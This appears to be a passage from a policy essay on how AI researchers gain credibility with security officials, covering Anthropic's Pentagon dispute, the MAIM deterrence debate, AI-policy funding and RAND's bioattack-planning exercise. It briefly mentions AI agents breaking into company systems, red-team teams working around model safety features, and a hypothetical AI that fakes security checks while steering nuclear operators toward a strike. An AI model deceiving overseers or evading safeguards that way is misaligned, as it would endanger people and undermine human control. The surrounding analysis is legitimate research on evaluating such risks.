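While Anthropic was asking officials to believe its warnings, it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, the government's largest department. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March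 the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage, and Anthropic went to court.

Amodei gave a technical finding as one of Anthropic's reasons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. Anthropic knew more about Claude's failures than almost anyone, so the claim deserved to be considered on its merits. But the company presented it to the Pentagon as a condition in a contract dispute, and officials treated it as a question of who was in charge. A university laboratory with the same test results would have had much less access to the Pentagon, though nobody could have accused it of trying to dictate terms to the armed forces.

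The quarrel also affected how officials received the news about Mythos. In April, Axios described the subject as a "hot potato" for members of the administration because of the fight with Anthropic. Axios also reported that a company official who listed the agencies Anthropic had briefed would not say whether the Pentagon was one of them. The dispute also makes the June export order harder to interpret. Officials may have acted on real fears about the models, on hostility to the company, or on both, and outsiders cannot tell which because the letter is unpublished. According to Lawfare, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. That request suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

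Security officials wanted what the company had even though they distrusted it. A person familiar with several intelligence agencies told Defense One in April that the agencies hoped to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. In December the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to change their cryptography after disclosures by AI companies, including Anthropic. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could check a cryptographic weakness themselves, so it did not have to trust the company to believe the result.

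## What makes AI researchers credible to security officials?

Officials can seldom check a claim about AI the way the NSA's mathematicians can check a proof, so they often have to decide whether to believe the researcher making it. They therefore also look at who paid for the work and whether the researcher's earlier warnings came true.

Belfield examined how far AI researchers could expect governments to listen to them. He used five conditions that the political scientist Mai'a Cross had set out for the success of expert communities. First, the issue should be uncertain and prominent. Second, the experts should have access to decision-makers and understand them. Third, respected data should be available, and the experts' goals should fit the norms of existing institutions. Fourth, the experts should get involved early, or at a technical stage of policymaking. Fifth, they should be more credible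 and more united than their opponents. In 2020 Belfield, who belonged to the community he was assessing, thought AI researchers met all five.

### The five conditions in 2026

AI still easily meets the first condition. Presidents discuss it at summits, and officials have had to respond to AI agents that broke into companies' systems. Belfield thought the sense of crisis might fade as the subject became familiar, but that new capabilities could keep creating policy problems, and the second prediction has proved more accurate.

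Access to security officials has become very unequal. Belfield could treat company and university researchers as one well-connected community. By 2026, company staff were briefing agencies on unreleased models, while civil society observers in Geneva had to leave the room before the final negotiations over autonomous weapons. An academic without a company's access usually needs a delegation or a committee aide to bring findings to officials.

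Researchers have far more data than in 2020, but most of it comes from tests of commercial models. Belfield warned that, until armies used autonomous weapons, a lack of figures on their humanitarian effects would weaken the case for a ban. Few such figures are publicly available even now. Numbers can also damage a researcher's credibility if their meaning is lost by the time they reach readers, as happened with Kenneth Payne's 95 percent figure.

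Early involvement explains much about which efforts succeeded. Chris McGuire proposed the nuclear pledge when the Pentagon had hardly thought about the subject. In Geneva, outsiders influenced the vocabulary in the first few years but could not save the text once governments had settled their positions. Belfield expected this, writing that the opportunity for influence might shrink but was unlikely to disappear.

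Lack of unity is now the main weakness in AI researchers' credibility with security officials. Expert agreement swayed officials in the TRIP project's 2017 experiment, but AI experts disagree about how soon very powerful systems will arrive and what governments should do about them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) set out to turn "polarized debates" into concrete strategies, which would have been unnecessary if the field agreed. Belfield suggested that people who favour working with armed forces might prove more united than those who oppose it. The partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors suggest he was right.

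### Knowing both fields

Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control at the National Security Council, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that he "can't hang with" McGuire in a conversation about what AI can do for nuclear policy. He said the same was largely true of many nuclear specialists who now work on AI. Such officials cannot judge a technical claim for themselves, so they need someone who can explain it in terms of their own work.

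Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, advise AI researchers to learn how arms-control experts think about agreements, strategic stability, verification and deterrence. They expect newcomers to question the belief that deterrence depends on being able to retaliate catastrophically. A researcher may reject that belief, but nuclear planners are unlikely to listen to one who cannot explain it.

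Knowing the history also helps a researcher anticipate objections. Anyone who proposes international inspections of AI will soon hear that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz say this is because governments and private industry have a stake in biological research, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the research also has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

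Some researchers propose investigating limits on the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in general-purpose ones, and call for experiments to test this. States would also have to agree which parts of a system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data or logs.

Fujimoto and Benz are less convincing when they imagine an AI in a nuclear command system that displays flawless security checks while steering its operators towards a pre-emptive strike. They do not explain where in the system the AI would sit or why officers would rely on it alone. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983, to show why people must be able to disobey a machine. Vaddi replies to such stories that nuclear states have since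 worked to ensure that no one person is in Petrov's position. An AI researcher who wants to persuade him would need to show how a model's error could get past the safeguards added since then.

Some questions need both technical and military expertise. Vaddi and McGuire disagree about whether AI will let armed forces find submarines by picking faint signals out of large amounts of sensor data. Vaddi doesn't think this is close, but says that even a 10 percent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire thinks planners cannot count on submarines staying hidden over the next five to ten years. A researcher who understood both signal processing and submarine operations could tell them what would have to be true for either view to be right.

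Few people have that combination, so some institutions commission specialists from both fields. In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by experts in AI, international relations and national security.

### The messenger

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who co-wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI centre. On 11 September 2026 he spoke at an Arms Control Association event in Washington. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the worst nuclear risks may not come from giving AI authority over weapons. He was more worried that AI would speed up decisions and shape "what commanders believe to be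 true".

Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist of RAND had made a similar argument in 2018. But officers cannot easily dismiss Shanahan as hostile to AI, because he spent years bringing it into the armed forces. He also uses their terminology. He distinguished nuclear command and control (the exercise of authority over the forces) from the hardware and software that make it possible, though he conceded that foreign officials had found the distinction pedantic.

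The Arms Control Association also draws on military authority in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, that quotes two successive commanders of American nuclear forces. One said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander meant this as good news, but Kimball used it as evidence, from a source critics would find hard to dispute, that the integration he was warning about had begun.

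The evidence that officials' trust in a finding depends on who presents it is indirect. Officials told the TRIP project that they rely heavily on colleagues and professional networks, but none of its surveys tested whether they respond differently to the same finding from a general and from a professor. Rank also does not guarantee accuracy, as the survey foreword's mistake about sample size showed.

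### Borrowing the language of deterrence

Researchers can also reach strategists by putting an AI problem in terms they already use. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. Under MAIM, states would deter each other from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres.

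The comparison between MAIM and MAD got strategists' attention, but they also knew exactly what MAD meant. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls the idea compelling but argues that it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Under MAD, a government able to retaliate could wait, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before its rival's project succeeds.

Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, also doubts the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in that progress at which to attack. He expects the two governments to end up watching each other with something close to paranoia.

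Others make the same point about intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal suggests. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, finds much value in Cold War thinking but lists the difficulty of seeing a rival cross a threshold among the first limits of the comparison.

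Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical". MAIM works by pre-emption, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They blame the danger on the race to superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to attack each other's projects whether or not anyone had a theory about it. They think agreed warnings, a ladder of limited steps, and inspections would make those attacks less likely. They also propose drawing a red line at AI systems that carry out AI research with full autonomy.

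They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example only partly supports their case, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI without outsiders noticing. Even METR needed Anthropic's internal data to measure the company's progress, and a foreign intelligence service would have to steal such data.

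If the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid, Hendrycks and his co-authors still have to demonstrate the stability that the name suggests. The same Cold War history can support opposite advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) use it to argue for making the AI industry more resilient, which Mazarr also recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening projects in ways that rivals might see as escalation. Either side could cite the ABM Treaty. Its limits on defences fit the case for leaving data centres exposed, but its aim of preserving the ability to retaliate fits the case for resilience.

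The borrowed vocabulary made it easier for strategists to say what they disagreed with, which is useful for a new idea even if they end up rejecting it. Their disagreement is evidence that specialists paid attention to the idea, but not that any government adopted it.

### Who pays

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before, placed the fellows. They worked at places including the Defense and State Departments, two congressional committees working on AI rules, and RAND, according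 to an extract from the report on The Living Library, a research website.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. They also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI early on, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

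Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. He said the fellows held a range of views on whether AI threatens human existence. The online news show TYT (2023) reported his answer but doubted it, and repeated Politico's comparison with a pro-Israel lobby group that paid for congressional fellows on Middle East policy.

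RAND's case was different because the money went to an institution with its own research standards. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023) and another $10.5 million that October (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose, and he put part of the money into training and research on technology policy. RAND says in its publications that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations".

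According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action on AI. The claim is somewhat more believable because he was speaking to colleagues rather than donors or the press, but it is still a leader's account of his own organisation's success.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the funder's influence as covert. That is too strong for the gifts to RAND, which anyone can look up, but a visitor to a senator's office would be unlikely to know who paid the adviser they were meeting. Zwetsloot's and RAND's assurances also leave part of the criticism unanswered, because a funder can influence policy without changing any findings, by choosing which questions to fund.

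Officials can look for findings that a donor would not have wanted. RAND published one about three months after the second gift, on a danger often cited by people who worry about advanced AI.

### A finding with a short life

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Three more teams with different backgrounds brought the total to 15.

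Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then rated each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) for both biological and operational feasibility. Mouton's team combined the two ratings by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3, lower than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

The teams with language models did not score significantly better or worse. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post, quotes RAND's remark that all the plans were "somewhere between being untenable and problematic". The post's title overstates the result, because a small study that finds no significant difference does not show that there is no effect. In a simple comparison of four teams with eight, the averages would have to differ by a large amount, about 1.4 standard deviations,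 to count as significant. A standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary between teams. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams mattered much more than access to a model.

Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND added a team of experienced language-model users partway through, because some teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. Contrary to the main result, this team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. One team is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the main result may have depended on how well people could use the models.

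Mouton and colleagues rightly cautioned that attack planning "currently" lay beyond the models, that they had tested models from summer 2023, and that they had not measured how far the models fell short. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter for policy readers, presented the study as an answer to a general question, and DailyAI quoted Mouton's warning that later models might be able to help. But Mouton and colleagues also wrote in their key findings, without giving a date, that language models "do not substantially increase the risks", so an aide who copied only that line would soon have been out of date.

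#### What came later

Later in 2024, two RAND researchers and three from Johns Hopkins University urged governments to move faster on testing in the *Nature* article *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A month later, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, OpenAI said it expected its next models to be able to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had.

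*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), another RAND publication, went further. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory task, judged the instructions accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) reported tests of seven AI agents. The agents could take the first steps in using specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

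The 2024 study may still be right about the models it tested. Mouton's team compared people who had a model with people who did not. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, so they could show that a model's answers were accurate but not how much they would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors reviewed earlier studies and found them immature and often speculative, with no sign of an immediate risk. Cohere sells language models, and the review came out before Lee's tests, but the review's criticism of methods still applies to part of this research. There is strong evidence that models have become more capable, but weaker evidence on how much they would help a real attacker.

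#### A brief that would have lasted

An accurate brief for an official in January 2024 could have had five lines:

1. In a 2023 exercise, teams that planned a fictional biological attack with one of two language models did not score significantly better than teams with only the internet.
2. The main comparison covered 12 teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect.
3. RAND did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan, or whether specialised biology software would help.
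4. The result applies to models available in summer 2023 and should not reassure anyone about later ones.
5. The new AI Safety Institute at the US standards agency should repeat the exercise with more teams whenever a much stronger model appears.

The brief is less striking than a headline saying that AI does not help terrorists, but every line of it is still true, so an official who used it in 2024 would not have had to retract anything in 2026.

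### Missile gaps and AI races

Researchers can also lose credibility by making a threat look bigger than it is. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force intelligence warned that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Outside experts contributed to the alarm through the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower in 1957. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, a new intelligence estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. By then the warnings had helped justify a large American build-up.

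Some analysts see a similar danger in talk of an AI race with China. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles that expect a sprint to artificial general intelligence, with a clear winner within a few years. It argues that a marathon is a better comparison, because countries will gain most from spreading AI through their economies. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) also objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, which had definite end points.

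The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have adopted a zero-sum view of the AI race. That may be true of many, but RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two of the best-known think tanks on the subject, have both published the opposite view.

Security specialists in the 2026 survey worried most about what adversaries might do with AI. Researchers are therefore tempted to talk about a race with China, which makes them more likely to get a meeting. But an official may take away the wrong message, as Vice President Vance seems to have done with "AI 2027", and respond to a warning about losing control of AI by wanting to build it faster.

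The comparison with the missile gap has limits. China does have strong AI companies and an army that wants to use their products, so the competition is real even if there is no finish line. Satellite photographs settled the argument about missiles within a few years, but no photograph can show how good a secret model is. Exaggerated or complacent claims about Chinese AI could therefore go uncorrected for much longer. Researchers can at least distinguish their claims about what a rival has built from those about what it might build.

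### Working without the secrets

Vaddi called the way armed forces are integrating AI "a well-kept secret", and most researchers have no security clearance. Mouton and colleagues stressed that they had used no classified information and had not chosen researchers for their clearances. This let them publish their methods for critics such as Walsh to examine. But an intelligence analyst who knew their scenarios were unrealistic might not have been free to say so.

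Researchers who cannot find out which model a military system uses can partly overcome this by giving officials a test to run in private. A university team found that a model mistook ambulances for military trucks in snow, but could not learn whether a particular drone used that model. The team could still give the procurement office a few hundred labelled photographs and state the error rate at which the drone would be unsafe. The office could then run the test without revealing the result or relying on the team's guess about what was inside the drone.

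Researchers with security clearances can tell whether a public finding applies to a real system, but outsiders can't check their reasons, and the researchers may need permission to publish. Many would find that uncomfortable. In a 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), 84 percent of machine-learning researchers thought a general description of methods should always be public, but only 22 percent thought the same of the trained model. Fifty-nine percent supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication.

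### Reluctance to work with armed forces

The same survey asked researchers about military work. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on them. But only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics, so most objected to particular uses rather than to any contact with the armed forces.

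Their distrust extended beyond those objections, however. When asked how much they trusted the American military to develop and use AI in the public interest, researchers in the United States gave an average score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with scores of 1.74 and 1.06. They also gave much less importance than the public to managing the risks of competition with China, a major concern for security officials.

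These answers are seven years old. Since then, Russia has invaded Ukraine, armed forces have begun using language models, and leading AI companies have sought defence contracts. The 17 percent response rate is another reason for caution, since people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Still, an officer who assumed that a visiting AI researcher distrusted the armed forces would often have been right.

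Refusing military work has sometimes given researchers influence. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre it had set up with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield recounts that KAIST soon made clear it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons. But it is easier to put pressure on a university that depends on its reputation among researchers than on a defence ministry that can hire other people.

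Officials may find a conditional objection easier to use. McGuire points out that Anthropic argued the technology for fully autonomous weapons was not yet ready, and did not reject such weapons forever. A general can then ask what level of reliability would be enough. A conditional objection also commits the researcher to accepting the weapon if it reaches that level, which many of those who signed the KAIST letter would presumably refuse to do.

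Researchers who could not accept such a bargain might still agree to test existing military systems. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about that kind of work, but officials in the 2026 survey said their agencies lacked it.
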